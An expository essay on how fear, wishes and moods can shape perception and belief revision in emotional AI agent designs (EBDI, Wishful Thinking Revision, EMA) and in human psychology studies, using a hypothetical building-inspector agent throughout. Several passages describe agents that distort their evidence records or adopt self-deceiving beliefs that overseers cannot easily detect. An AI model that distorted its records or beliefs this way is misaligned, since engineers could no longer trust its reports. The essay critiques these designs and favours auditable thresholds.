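Witt, Taylor and colleagues show in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* that this inference fails. They simulated observers judging whether a line was long (7 cm) or short (5 cm) under the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter if they point inwards. The tails changed the length each observer perceived, but the observers always answered "long" when that length exceeded 6 cm. The illusion was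 perceptual by design, yet it changed c and not d′.

Outward tails make both lines look longer, so the lines remain about as easy to tell apart but look longer than 6 cm more often. If fear made every crack and shadow look slightly more like a crack, the inspector's c would fall in the same way, even though the inspector had not relaxed its standard.

Zhou's most informative test on this point doesn't rely on c. When Zhou added fear only while the model was describing the building, the model flagged 17 of the 18 additional unsafe buildings. When fear was added only at the second stage, after the description was fixed, the model flagged one. So fear changed how the model described the evidence, before it applied any rule about when to post red. That looks more like altered perception than a lower threshold for closing a building.

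A written description is also a report, and the model could have registered the same cracks but described them differently. The average severity in the descriptions rose both when Zhou added fear and when Zhou subtracted it, although the postings moved in opposite directions, so fear did not simply make the damage sound worse. Agreement on the type of construction fell to 27 of the 65 buildings. An engineer who wanted only a more cautious inspector would also get one that described the building's materials differently.

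### Wishful seeing and its critics

The same dispute about people dates from the mid-twentieth century. In *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026) describe a well-known experiment by Balcetis and Dunning (2006). Participants learned that the kind of animal they saw, a farm animal or a sea creature, would predict whether they got pleasant or unpleasant food. The crucial picture could be seen as a donkey or a seal, and most people reported the animal that went with the pleasant food.

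Results like this persuaded many psychologists. In *Précis of "Cognition does not affect perception"*, Firestone (2019) quotes researchers who considered it generally accepted that people tend to see what they want to see, and others who thought the line between perception and thought might be vanishing. Firestone disagrees. He and Brian Scholl examined hundreds of studies in which beliefs, desires or emotions supposedly changed what people saw. In *Cognition does not affect perception*, they conclude that none of these studies provides compelling evidence and that a handful of mistakes can account for them all.

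Some of those mistakes are relevant to the donkey and the seal. Participants may guess what answer the researcher expects and give it. They may find the drawing ambiguous and give the answer they would prefer to be true. Or their wish may change which part of the drawing they look at, which changes what reaches the eye but not how the brain interprets it.

The article drew many replies. Vinson, Abney and colleagues (2017) objected in *Perception, As You Make It* that it treats vision as though it happened outside any context. Other critics thought it a mistake to separate such intertwined processes, or pointed to theories in which the brain uses predictions to interpret its input from the start. If these critics are right, there may be no clear boundary between perception and judgment. A designer still needs to know whether an agent's wishes have altered its record of the evidence or only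 its conclusion, because a conclusion is much easier to correct afterwards.

Yuan Chang Leong and colleagues (2019) tried to measure both kinds of bias at once. They showed people images that blended a face with a scene and paid them for correctly reporting which was stronger. Before each image, a teammate bet on one of the two, and the participant shared in the win or loss. The image alone settled the bet, so participants would earn the most by ignoring the bet when they reported what they saw. They still tended to report the category that would win them money. When an opponent made the bet, they leaned away from the category the opponent had named, so merely reading the word "face" can't explain the bias.

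Leong and colleagues analysed the answers with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts between two boundaries, one for each answer, and the person responds when it reaches one. The researchers interpreted a starting point closer to the desired answer as a response bias, because the person needs less evidence to give that answer. They interpreted a faster drift of the total towards the desired answer as a perceptual bias, because each moment of looking adds more evidence for it. The model fitted best when motivation affected both the starting point and the drift. In brain scans, the bias in the starting point was associated with activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, and the bias in drift with activity in visual areas that respond to faces and scenes. *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing*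 reviews further evidence for separate brain systems behind the two biases.

Drift is weaker evidence about perception than this interpretation requires. *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation* (2019) found that when people deliberately became readier to report a target, the drift changed and the starting point did not. Leong and colleagues recognised this problem, so they also scanned their participants' brains. But Wolf and colleagues question whether brain scans can settle the matter, because where people look and how they respond can also alter activity in brain areas that earlier studies linked to motivated perception.

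### Watching the eyes instead of asking

Wolf and colleagues wanted to measure perception without depending on what people choose to report. They asked 20 people to follow two moving dots with their eyes, one after the other, and say which was faster. People's eyes tend to follow the motion they perceive, and without a bonus, their eye movements agreed closely with their reports (correlation 0.95). The researchers then offered 10 cents for correctly picking one dot and 1 cent for correctly picking the other. The reports shifted strongly towards the better-paid answer, by 1.75 on the researchers' measure of bias. The eye movements shifted by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

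This is the most direct evidence that a wish can change what people report without changing what they see. The study tested 20 people, which is enough to rule out a large perceptual bias but not a small one. The confidence interval for the eye movements extends to nearly half a standard deviation in either direction.

Their other experiments suggest that gaze explains much of what looked like wishful seeing. In one, 60 people searched for digits hidden in visual noise at two locations, and correct detections usually paid more at one of them. People were slightly more sensitive to digits at the higher-paying location (0.63 against 0.45), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Their eyes also tended to land closer to that location, and the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for gaze. With most of the ambiguous pictures, people's gaze began to move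 about 300 milliseconds before they reported a switch in what they saw. When Wolf and colleagues made people look at particular spots, where they looked influenced which version they reported.

This explanation has a gap, because forcing people to look at one spot or another had no significant effect on which animal they saw in the donkey-seal figure that Balcetis and Dunning used. Wolf and colleagues also didn't reward people for seeing one version of the ambiguous pictures, so none of their experiments showed the whole sequence from wish to gaze to percept.

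Even so, the evidence favours the sceptics about whether wishes change how the brain interprets the same input. Wishes clearly affect what people report and where they look, but nobody has convincingly shown this further effect. If it did occur, it would be doubtful that the resulting experience could justify a belief. If wishes instead changed where the inspector looked, that would be another case of selective evidence.

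### What fear does to the evidence people demand

Most of those experiments used money or food to make people want something, and fear may work differently. In *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019) paid people to judge whether they were in a state that brought mostly gains or one that brought mostly losses. The participants could not control which state they were in and earned most by being accurate, but they needed less evidence to conclude that they were in the good state, and stopped sampling sooner when they did.

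Threat has the opposite effect. *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* (2021) found that people who felt threatened accepted bad news on weaker evidence than people who did not feel threatened. According to the drift-diffusion analysis, this was due to a faster drift towards the undesirable conclusion. This is the closest human parallel to the frightened building inspector, which also declared danger on less evidence.

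Lasting anxiety may have a similar effect. *Modeling Trait Anxiety* describes a 2010 experiment in which White and colleagues asked people to sort strings of letters into words and non-words. Anxious people's drift rates were higher for threatening words than for neutral ones, although neither their speed nor their accuracy alone differed significantly. This result could reflect better sensitivity to threats rather than a lower criterion, since people can recognise threatening words more efficiently without seeing threats where there are none.

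Other results fit less neatly. In *The Impact of Top-Down Attention on Emotion Ensemble Perception*, Ngai and Jin (2025) had people judge the overall expression of a group of faces. Those attending to fear called the group fearful less often and took longer to decide. Their decision boundaries had moved further apart, so they wanted more evidence before giving either answer. They were looking for fear in others and were not necessarily afraid themselves, so the study doesn't contradict the threat experiment. *The effect of anxiety and its interplay with social cues when perceiving aggressive behaviour* (2024) found that threat altered the starting point in an unexpected way, but the researchers warned that their task made starting points hard to measure.

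"Fear makes people cautious" can describe two different changes. A frightened person may report danger on less evidence, or may wait for more evidence before reporting anything. The first change would make the inspector close buildings sooner, while the second would make it take more photographs with people still inside. A designer who copies human fear without choosing between these changes could get either.

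### Moving the criterion openly

An inspector can flag more buildings without being afraid. People can change their criterion as a deliberate strategy, and a program can do it by lowering the probability at which it posts red. A designer who knows how harmful each kind of error is can calculate the right threshold from good estimates of the probabilities.

Zhou considers lowering the threshold instead and argues that fear did better. With 38 red postings each, the frightened model found 28 unsafe buildings and raised 10 false alarms, while the figures for the lowered threshold imply 25 and 13. A difference of three buildings is too small to settle the matter, but Zhou's argument is still a real objection to relying on the threshold alone. The model's probabilities were poor, and rescaling them would not help because the buildings would stay in the same order of apparent danger.

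Better descriptions would help far more than either method. When Zhou gave the second stage the dataset's own descriptions of the damage, d′ rose from 1.521 to 2.416. The criterion stayed high, at 0.907, but an open threshold can fix that. For comparison, Zhou also wrote a simple rule that posts red if there is severe collapse, leaning or structural distortion, and yellow if one of these is moderate or some lesser hazard is severe. The rule matched the official labels for 81.5% of the test buildings, while the model matched 69.2% even with the dataset's descriptions.

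An open threshold also leaves the description of the building unchanged, so other people can use it for different purposes. Suppose the residents have already moved out and an engineer wants to raise the threshold again. With an open threshold, the engineer only has to change one number. If fear has shaped the description, the engineer can't tell how much of the reported damage is actually in the wall. Another engineer who read the same description and added the usual safety margin would unknowingly count the caution twice.

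The fear in this study could not help the inspector distinguish dangerous buildings from safe ones, and neither could a threshold. Zhou added the same amount of fear for every building and derived it from photographs unrelated to earthquakes, so it was closer to incidental affect than to a reaction to the cracks. Fear that rose in front of only some buildings might improve sensitivity as well as lower the criterion, but only if it rose more often in front of the unsafe ones.

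## How affect enters rules for revising beliefs

An agent can look in the right places and describe accurately what it sees, yet still end up with conflicting information. Suppose the inspection agent believes that every building with a green tag is safe. It sees a green tag on a door and concludes that the building is safe, but then an engineer radios that the building is unsafe. The rule about tags, the sighting of the tag and the engineer's message cannot all be right, and the agent cannot tell by logic alone which is wrong. It wants to finish the street before dark, so it would prefer the message to be wrong. Several designers of emotional agents have let wishes and moods of this kind influence which information the agent rejects.

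### What logic leaves open

The standard theory of belief revision is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. An AGM agent always accepts new information, and it gives up as few of its old beliefs as it can while staying consistent. The inspector would therefore accept the engineer's message and drop either the rule about tags or its belief that the tag is green. To choose, it needs a ranking of its beliefs by how reluctantly it would give them up. The theory sets conditions on this ranking but does not provide it.

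Pimentel and Cravo (2013), in *Goal-based denial and wishful thinking*, object to both features. They ask why an agent should always prefer new information to what it already believes, and how an agent acting on its own could produce the order. Affect is one of several possible answers. Falappa, García and Simari, in *Belief Dynamics and Defeasible Argumentation in Rational Agents*, give BDI agents a revision procedure that can reject new information and does not use emotions. The inspector could also rank its beliefs by how reliable their sources are, or by how many other beliefs depend on them. Anyone who proposes to use affect has to explain what it adds to these alternatives.

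### Emotion as an input to revision

The simplest way to let affect in is to add it to the list of things that the belief revision function receives. Puică and Florea (2013), in *Emotional Belief-Desire-Intention Agent Model*, do this twice:

perceive: Env × E → P

brf: P × B × E → B

In the first line, the agent's percepts (P) depend on the environment (Env) and its emotions (E). In the second, its new beliefs depend on its percepts, its old beliefs (B) and its emotions. Puică and Florea require the new beliefs to be consistent, but these formulas do not specify how fear would change them. Fear could make one agent gullible and another stubborn, and both would fit the design.

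Alfonso, Vivancos and Botti, in *Towards Formal Modeling of Affective Agents in a BDI Architecture*, go further and give affect its own component, the "affective modulator of beliefs", which handles beliefs as they enter or leave the agent's memory. Their example is a card player who loses several hands and comes to doubt their own skill. But the default version of the component adds and removes beliefs exactly as it would without affect, because Alfonso and colleagues thought that anything more would make the default too complex. A programmer who wants mood to change beliefs still has to write the rule. The agents also have an adjustable "rationality level", which controls how much affect influences the choice of a plan but has no effect on beliefs.

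Puică and Florea also describe an earlier design by Padgham and Taylor, in which an emotion that passes a threshold gives the agent the belief that it feels that emotion. They consider this a weakness because the emotion does not influence reasoning directly, but it looks more like a strength for an agent that has to be accurate. The belief "I am afraid" is true, and the inspector can infer from it that the building is dangerous only by using a rule that an engineer can find and question.

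### Anger at liars

Jiang, Vidal and Huhns (2007), in *EBDI*, specify when emotion acts on belief. Their agent collects candidate beliefs from its senses and from messages. The candidates set off a primary emotion, which is a quick reaction such as fear of a threat, and the agent then revises its beliefs in the light of that emotion:

brf-in: E × I × (B ∪ Bp ∪ Bm) → B

Here I stands for the agent's intentions, and Bp and Bm are the candidate beliefs from perception and from messages. Emotion adjusts the priority of beliefs, which helps an agent with little time decide faster. According to Puică and Florea, the agent deletes its lowest-priority beliefs when its memory is full, so emotion could also affect what it forgets.

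After the agent chooses what to do, it may feel a secondary emotion, such as anger that follows fear. If its emotion has changed and there is time, it revises its beliefs again. No new information arrives between the two revisions, so a change of feeling can change what the agent believes without new evidence.

Jiang and colleagues tested the design in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which agents push tiles into holes. Tiles and holes appear at random and vanish after 60 cycles. Each agent sees only what is in front of it, so it relies partly on messages, which may be lies. One agent always told the truth and another always lied. The emotional agent became angry with agents that lied to it and thankful to agents that told it the truth, and it lowered or raised the priority of their messages accordingly. In dozens of runs, it had always filled the most holes by the end.

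Anger helped here because it recorded which agents had lied. An agent that has lied before is more likely to be lying now, so it makes sense to give its messages less weight. But the two rivals lacked more than emotions, since Jiang and colleagues do not describe either of them as keeping track of who had lied. A plain count of each agent's past lies might have worked just as well. Testing whether anger adds anything would have required comparing the emotional agent with one that kept such a count.

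### Mood and the choice between old and new

In Pimentel and Cravo's *Affective Revision* (2005), the agent's mood determines whether it prefers new information or its old beliefs. The emotions it anticipates also help determine how hard each belief is to change. The design draws on psychological research. Alfonso and colleagues summarise the usual view that people in a negative mood question their beliefs more and accept new information more readily.

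If two equally reliable surveyors disagreed about a building, a cheerful inspector would believe the first report it received and a gloomy inspector would believe the last. Neither would be judging the reports on their merits. An AGM agent has a similar fault because it always believes the latest report, but its choice does not depend on mood.

Still, the rule has some merit. If mood is a running average of recent emotional episodes, as one proposal suggests, a low mood may mean that the agent's plans have been failing. One likely cause is outdated beliefs, in which case the agent should be readier to accept new ones. But a low mood with an unrelated cause also makes the agent readier to accept new beliefs. An artificial agent could avoid this problem by counting its failed predictions directly.

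### Believing what you like

*See What You Want, Believe What You Like* (Paglieri, 2005) separates data, the information an agent has stored, from beliefs, the data it accepts. Each datum has four properties. Its credibility depends on the other data that support or contradict it. Its importance is how much other data the agent would have to revise if it revised this datum. Its relevance is its usefulness for the agent's goals. Its likeability is the value of a goal that would be fulfilled if the datum were true, or zero if there is none.

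Relevance determines which data the agent considers at all, as attention does. Likeability can then affect which of those data it believes, and how strongly. Paglieri describes three agents with different rules. Suppose each receives two messages with a credibility of 0.7 and an importance of 0.4. One reports that the last building on the street is safe, which matches an important goal (likeability 0.9). The other reports that a side gate is open, which matches a trivial one (likeability 0.1).

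| Agent | Accepts a datum if | Strength of the belief | "The building is safe" | "The gate is open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full realist | credibility > 0.5 | credibility | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Open-minded realist | credibility > 0.6 | average of credibility, importance and likeability | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Wishful thinker | credibility > 0.8 × (1 − likeability) | credibility × (importance + likeability) | 0.91 | rejected |

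The wishful thinker accepts the message about the building at any credibility above 0.08, but accepts the one about the gate only above 0.72. It also becomes more confident that the building is safe than the message warrants.

Likeability doesn't affect which messages the open-minded realist accepts, but it does affect how strongly the agent believes them. The agent is much more confident about the building than about the gate, although the evidence for each is equally good. A list of its beliefs without their strengths would look unbiased. If the agent used those strengths as probabilities when deciding what to do, its wishes would influence its actions.

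In this model, emotion can give the agent new goals, which change what is relevant and likeable, or it can alter the settings of the selection rule. For instance, fear may make some people require less credibility before they act, while also making them care more about credibility than likeability. A frightened agent can therefore change its beliefs by applying a new rule to old data. Data the agent rejects can stay in its memory, so it can look at them again when it calms down, a safeguard that many other designs lack.

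Paglieri is confident that an agent with limited resources should favour relevant information, but he is more cautious about favouring pleasant information. He thinks this may protect an agent's confidence or keep the agent trying in desperate circumstances, but he does not claim that it is generally rational. He infers from Kunda's work that likeability probably supports a belief only until the person finds better grounds.

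### Wishful Thinking Revision

Pimentel and Cravo later developed a more detailed procedure, Wishful Thinking Revision (WTR). It works as follows.

1. The agent stores every reason it has for a proposition as a "support". A support lists the proposition, where it came from and which other propositions it depends on. The origin can be an observation, a named agent who communicated it, a derivation from other propositions, or a wish.
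2. Each of the agent's goals produces one support of the wishful kind. If the agent wants to own a boat, the wish counts as a weak reason to believe that it owns one.
3. Each support has a strength. A communicated support is stronger if the speaker is more credible. A wishful support is stronger if the goal is more important and if the agent has a higher wishful-thinking coefficient, a number from 0 up to 1 that represents its susceptibility. A derived support is weaker if its premises are less certain. Having more supports for a proposition strengthens the agent's belief in it.
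4. The agent gathers everything it has observed, heard or wished for and works out which sets of these propositions are consistent.
5. It gives each candidate set a score and believes the set with the highest score, along with whatever it has derived from that set.

The score has two parts:

preference = number of certainties + r, where 0 < r < 1

The certainties are the propositions in the set that the agent has observed or heard and is absolutely sure of. The remainder, r, depends on how many other propositions the set contains, how strongly the agent's evidence supports them, and how likeable the whole set is. Strong beliefs that important goals have been achieved make a set more likeable, and strong beliefs that they have not make it less so. Because r is always less than 1, a set's likeability can never outweigh a certainty.

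That protects the agent from its wishes only if its certainties are correct. In Pimentel and Cravo's example, an observation counts as a certainty. An inspector that misread a shadow as a crack would keep believing in the crack no matter how many engineers disagreed, unless it also had a conflicting certainty.

The agent also notices only the contradictions it has worked out. If it never combines two beliefs that together imply something terrible, nothing prompts it to revise either. People who drop an unpleasant line of thought before reaching its conclusion may protect their beliefs in much the same way.

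### The mother on flight 17

Pimentel and Cravo illustrate WTR with an agent who wants to own a boat and, much more strongly, wants her mother to be alive (an importance of 0.95). She observes that she has no boat, which settles that question. David, whose word has a strength of 0.5, tells her that her mother boarded flight 17. A news reporter with a credibility of 0.8 then announces that flight 17 has crashed with no survivors.

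The agent realises that the two reports together mean that her mother is dead, which conflicts with her wish. She can't believe at once that her mother boarded, that everyone on the flight died, and that her mother is alive, so each candidate set leaves out one of these beliefs. The table gives the scores of the sets that include her observation about the boat. The sets in which she believes she has a boat all score about 1 lower.

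| What the agent would believe | David says she boarded | Bruno says so too | Susan says she did not board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her mother boarded and is alive, and the crash report is wrong | 1.749 | 1.804 | 1.804 |
| The crash report is right, but her mother was not on the flight and is alive | 1.793 | 1.793 | 1.846 |
| Her mother boarded, the crash report is right, and her mother is dead | 1.790 | 1.819 | 1.819 |

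When the agent has only David's word that her mother boarded, she goes into denial. She rejects his report because it is weaker than the reporter's, and believes without evidence that her mother is alive.

Then Bruno, whose credibility is 0.8, tells her that her mother boarded. The strength of that claim rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the value she would get by treating the claim as false only if both informants were wrong (1 − 0.5 × 0.2). This raises the scores of the sets that include the claim, and she accepts that her mother is dead. If Bruno had confirmed the crash instead, she would have stayed in denial, because David's report would still have been easy to reject.

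Finally, Susan, whose credibility is 0.6, says that the mother did not board. On the evidence alone, the agent should side with David and Bruno, since even Bruno alone is more credible than Susan. But Susan's report and the agent's wish are together enough to return the agent to denial.

Like the people Kunda described, the agent cannot simply believe what she wants. She needs either a weak report to reject or a favorable one to rely on. If she has neither, she accepts the unwelcome conclusion.

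The flight 17 example also shows why Pimentel and Cravo score whole sets of beliefs. The agent has no goal about the flight itself. She wants her mother not to have boarded only because she believes the flight crashed, and she would not have this preference if she stopped believing in the crash. Paglieri's model gives a datum a likeability of zero unless it directly fulfils a goal, so "my mother did not board" would have no appeal.

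### How far the agent departs from her evidence

Treating credibility as a probability gives a rough check on the agent's beliefs, although it is not one in WTR. Suppose that each informant is right as often as their credibility suggests, that they make mistakes independently, and that the agent starts with no opinion about whether her mother boarded. The probability that her mother died in the crash is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 after David's report and the news. Bruno's report raises it to 0.64, and Susan's lowers it to 0.58.

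By this measure, her first denial is less unreasonable than it looks. If she had to choose, "alive" would be the better guess, although she reaches it for a bad reason. Her second denial is worse, because by then her mother is more likely dead than alive.

Removing her wishes would not make her a good judge either. Nothing would then conflict with the first two reports, so she would accept both and conclude that her mother was dead, on the word of someone she only half trusts. WTR limits the damage by recording that such a belief is weak. But a daughter with a credence of 0.40 would probably ring the airline, and a procedure that makes her pick one story may hide how much she still has to find out.

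### Breaking ties and creating beliefs

*The role of goals in belief selection* considers the mildest way desires can affect belief revision, which is to break ties between sets of propositions that an agent has equal reason to believe. Suppose someone wants to eat at a restaurant and believes that it is open, that it closes on public holidays and that today is a public holiday. These beliefs can't all be true. If they have equally good grounds for thinking that the restaurant is open and that today is a holiday, they might as well give up the belief about the holiday. At worst, they will waste a drive, whereas if they gave up the belief that the restaurant was open, they might miss a dinner.

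This is good advice about where to drive, but it isn't a reason to believe the restaurant is open. A person who gave each possibility a credence of 0.5 would make the same trip, because a missed dinner is worse than a wasted drive. They would also remember that they were unsure, and might phone ahead. Someone who settled the tie by believing the restaurant is open may tell a friend that it is, and the friend will take that as information.

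In the flight example, after Susan's report, the claim that the mother boarded has a strength of 0.9 and the claim that she did not has a strength of 0.6, but the agent's wish overrides that difference. Pimentel and Cravo call this a passive effect of wishful thinking because the wish only biases how the agent resolves a conflict that the evidence has already created. They contrast it with active effects, in which a wish causes a belief or triggers a revision by itself. For example, when the agent first hears of the crash, David and the reporter don't contradict each other, and the conflict arises only because she wants her mother to be alive.

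A designer could let affect break ties without allowing either of the stronger effects. In WTR, this would mean removing the wishful supports, scoring the sets without likeability, and using likeability only to choose between sets with equal scores. Exact ties would be rare in a system that scores to three decimal places, so the designer would also have to decide how close two scores must be to count as equal. Likeability would settle far more cases with a margin of 0.01 than with one of 0.001.

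### Changing a belief to feel better

In WTR, a goal favours the corresponding belief whether or not the agent is upset. In the EMA model, named after Richard Lazarus's book *Emotion and Adaptation*, an agent instead changes its beliefs in response to distress. The agent first appraises an event, for example by how desirable and likely it is and who is responsible for it. It then copes with the resulting emotion, either by acting on the world or by changing the beliefs and desires that produced the emotion, and appraises the situation again. In *EMA*, Marsella and Gratch (2009) argue against dividing appraisal into fast and slow kinds, which they think confuses appraisal with inference. In their view, a single process can account for both quick and slow emotional reactions.

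Suppose the inspector's distress equals the badness of an outcome multiplied by its probability. If a collapse has a loss of 100 and a probability of 0.31, the distress is 31. The inspector can reduce this by closing the building so that nobody gets hurt. It can also leave the building open and resort to wishful thinking, lowering its credence in a collapse to 0.10 and so its distress to 10. Or it can keep the credence at 0.31 and care only a third as much about a collapse, which psychologists call distancing and which reduces its distress by about the same amount.

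All three responses make the inspector feel better, but only closing the building makes anyone safer. Coping lets probability and utility affect each other, though decision theory keeps them separate. People may come to think a good outcome more likely because they want it, or want it less because it is unlikely.

Another difference is that EMA adjusts a belief's probability and allows inconsistencies, whereas WTR removes the belief and looks for a consistent set. An agent using EMA can therefore become less sure that her mother boarded without rejecting anyone's report outright. EMA seems closer to the way people play down bad news, but WTR makes it easier to see which report the agent had to reject.

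Ito, Pynadath and Marsella (2010) describe self-deception in terms of decision theory. Their agent works out which beliefs it would like to have, shifts its actual beliefs towards or away from them, and then chooses an action based on the shifted beliefs. They show that self-deception benefits such an agent in some situations.

The inspector's credence that the building is unsafe is 0.31, and it would like that to be 0. If it shifts its credence halfway, to 0.155, leaving the building open has an expected loss of 15.5 and closing it has one of about 4.2, so the inspector still closes the building. Its decision changes only when its credence falls below about 0.048, which is about 85% of the way to 0. A modest amount of self-deception does no harm here because a missed collapse is so much worse than a needless closure. When the two losses are closer in size, a smaller shift is enough to change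 the decision.

### What each design is for

Designers want some characters to hold distorted beliefs. Marsella and Gratch built their early model of coping for virtual characters in military training. In one scenario, a sergeant at the scene of an accident deals with his guilt by angrily blaming someone else. Learning to lead includes learning to recognise such behaviour in oneself and in others, so a sergeant who assigned blame impartially would be less useful to the trainee. The daughter who denies her mother's death would be equally convincing in an interactive drama.

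The same belief is a fault in an inspector. A program that rejects an engineer's report because it wants to finish early helps nobody, however human that may be. The Tileworld agent is an intermediate case, since its emotion tracked a fact about its informants and helped it act well. A designer who wants that benefit would be safest finding out what the emotion tracks and giving the agent that information directly.

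A care robot that has to predict how its user will take bad news could run WTR or EMA as a model of the user. It would store the result as a belief about the user, such as "she thinks her mother is alive," and form its own belief about the mother through a separate procedure that doesn't take wishes into account.

WTR suits this arrangement well because it labels wishes as wishes. An engineer can list every belief supported by a wish, delete those supports and run the revision again. The engineer would also have to remove likeability from the scores, since it can decide which of two reports is accepted without leaving a label on either. When emotion is just one input to a revision function, the engineer may have nothing to list or delete.

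### How well the designs match people

Designers of these models often cite psychology, but few have compared their agents with people. Jiang and colleagues tested theirs in a simulated grid. Alfonso and colleagues left validation for later and illustrated their architecture with a simulated prisoner's dilemma, in which one prisoner stayed silent, was betrayed, became agitated and betrayed the other in the next round. The mood change affected the prisoner's action, so the example did not test how mood changes beliefs. Paglieri presented his model as work in progress.

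The flight example has the same limitation. It shows that WTR can produce denial, but Pimentel and Cravo chose the scenario and the numbers, and the agent's first denial depends on a difference of 0.003 between two scores. WTR also lets the designer choose the formulas for the strength of supports and beliefs, as long as they behave sensibly, for instance by giving more weight to more credible speakers. Another designer could follow all the rules and get an agent who accepted her mother's death at once. Finding out which version is more like a person would require measuring how credible people find their informants, how much they want something to be true, and what they end up believing.

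EMA is the main exception. Its designers compared it with data on people's emotions and coping in situations that unfold over time. In 2009, they tested its predictions on people playing a competitive board game for money, measuring how the players' beliefs, desires and intentions changed as they won or lost. The results supported several of the predictions, but showed that the model's account of wishful thinking needed extending and that people coped in different ways. A single wishful-thinking coefficient per person, as in WTR, may be too simple to capture this.

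## When a feeling is evidence

Wishful Thinking Revision counts a wish as a weak reason to believe that the wish has come true. That can't make an inspector more accurate, because wanting a building to be sound doesn't make it sound. Fear can be better evidence, because an agent that has inspected thousands of buildings may have learned to react to signs that it can't describe and that its calculation leaves out, such as a slight lean or a faint grinding noise. An inspector that ignored such fear would lose information about the building.

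### What fear adds to the cracks

A feeling is evidence for a proposition to the extent that it is likelier when the proposition is true than when it is false, given what the agent already knows. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is:

likelihood ratio = P(fear | unsafe, K) / P(fear | safe, K)

K stands for everything the agent already knows. To update its belief, the agent multiplies its odds by this ratio.

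After seeing the cracks, the inspector has a credence of 0.31 that the building is unsafe, or odds of 4 to 9. Suppose that fear arises in 60% of unsafe buildings and 20% of safe ones, and that within each group it is as common in buildings with cracks as in those without. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so the odds become 4/9 × 3 = 4/3 and the inspector's credence rises to 0.57. Calm would also be evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so it would lower the credence from 0.31 to 0.18.

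Now suppose the cracks alone cause the fear. The inspector feels afraid at 73% of cracked buildings and 7% of uncracked ones, whether or not they are safe. Because cracks are more common in unsafe buildings, fear still arises in 60% of unsafe buildings and 20% of safe ones, as before. But the inspector has already taken the cracks into account. Among cracked buildings, fear is equally common in safe and unsafe ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the credence should stay at 0.31.

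The same fear can still be evidence for someone who doesn't know about the cracks, even if the cracks caused it. A colleague who can't see the building, and hears over the radio only that the inspector is afraid, should raise their credence from 0.10 to 0.25 in both cases.

The fear is evidence for the inspector itself only if it responds to something the inspector's calculation missed. This is hard to arrange if emotions arise from what an agent believes and wants, as they do in the belief-desire theory of emotion, which Reisenzein (2009) develops as a computational model. If the fear came entirely from beliefs that the inspector had already used in its calculation, it could add nothing.

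### How people use their moods

People often treat their feelings as information without checking where the feelings came from. *Mood as Information* (Schwarz and Clore, 2003) says that people evaluate things partly by asking themselves, "How do I feel about this?" They may then mistake a mood they were already in for a reaction to the thing they are judging. The main rival explanation was that moods affect judgment through memory, because a sad person recalls sad events and judges accordingly.

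In 1983, Schwarz and Clore published an experiment designed to separate the two explanations. Participants sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room. The researchers told some of them that the room had made other students tense and depressed, told others that it had made students elated, and told the rest nothing. Each participant then described a happy or sad event from their own life in detail and rated how satisfied they were with their life.

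The sad memories had little effect on people who could blame the room for how they felt. If the memories themselves were responsible, blaming the room should have made little difference, since everyone in the sad group had just been dwelling on a sad event. The explanation mattered only in sad moods, perhaps because people look harder for the cause of a bad mood than of a good one.

Schwarz and Clore think people assume, without consciously deciding to, that whatever comes to mind, including a feeling, bears on what they are thinking about. People stop assuming this only when something draws their attention to another cause. The assumption is a reasonable default if most feelings that arise when someone looks at a thing are reactions to it. It works less well for moods than for emotions, because a mood such as irritation can outlast the memory of its cause and affect judgments of whatever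 comes next.

What a feeling indicates also depends on the question the person is answering. If a story was supposed to be sad and the reader feels happy, the reader may conclude that the story failed. Some psychologists infer from such results that a good mood can indicate something bad. Schwarz and Clore reply that the happy feeling still indicates that the story is enjoyable, and an enjoyable story is a poor sad story. Västfjäll and colleagues describe another experiment, in which people who had spent time in a pleasant room were more satisfied with their lives but less satisfied with their housing. The room seems to have improved their mood and also raised their standards for rooms.

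### The weather study and its replications

In Schwarz and Clore's second and far better-known experiment, an interviewer telephoned students on the first sunny days of spring or on days well into a spell of rain, and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Students were less satisfied on rainy days, unless the interviewer had first drawn their attention to the weather. Among students whose attention was not drawn to it, average satisfaction was 6.57 out of 10 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy days (reported in Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden, 2015). The study had only 84 respondents in six groups, or about 14 per group if the groups were equal.

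Feddersen and colleagues matched weather records to a large Australian survey. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) reports that the effect of weather was basically zero across about 90,000 observations. Lucas and Lawless studied a million Americans and also found no effect, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season.

Simonsohn considers several defences of the original result. The students were no happier than usual on the sunny days, which counts against the defence that those days might have affected mood more than ordinary sunny days do because they came after months of grey. The difference came from the rainy days, which resembled the days before them. The students had also been judging other things all day before the telephone rang, much like people answering a long survey. This weakens a second defence, that people in a long survey may already have attributed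 their mood to earlier questions. The original effect is also suspiciously large. At 1.7 points, it exceeds the gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed.

Schwarz objected that the 1983 study was about how people misattribute their moods, and that the large surveys did not measure mood. His objection defends the theory, but if the weather barely changes people's moods, the experiment's comparison of sunny and rainy days is still a poor way to test what moods do. Simonsohn agrees that the failure to replicate does not refute the theory.

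Some later studies do find that weather matters a little. Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad's *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction* found a statistically significant effect in two Canadian health surveys, stronger among women and people in poor health. PsyPost's *Can sunshine make you happier* describes a large study in which sunshine had a modest effect on how people felt. A study with about 14 people in each group could not reliably detect an effect of that size.

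Other tests of the theory have mixed results. Some of the best support comes from Pillaud and Ric's *The Affect Misattribution Procedure Revisited*. In this procedure, people judge an unfamiliar target just after seeing a pleasant or unpleasant picture, and they usually like the target more after a pleasant one. Pillaud and Ric propose that people ask themselves whether the target is pleasant and take a good feeling as a "yes". In three preregistered experiments, slight changes to the answer options cancelled the effect once and reversed it twice. This would be surprising if the pictures simply made the targets look nicer.

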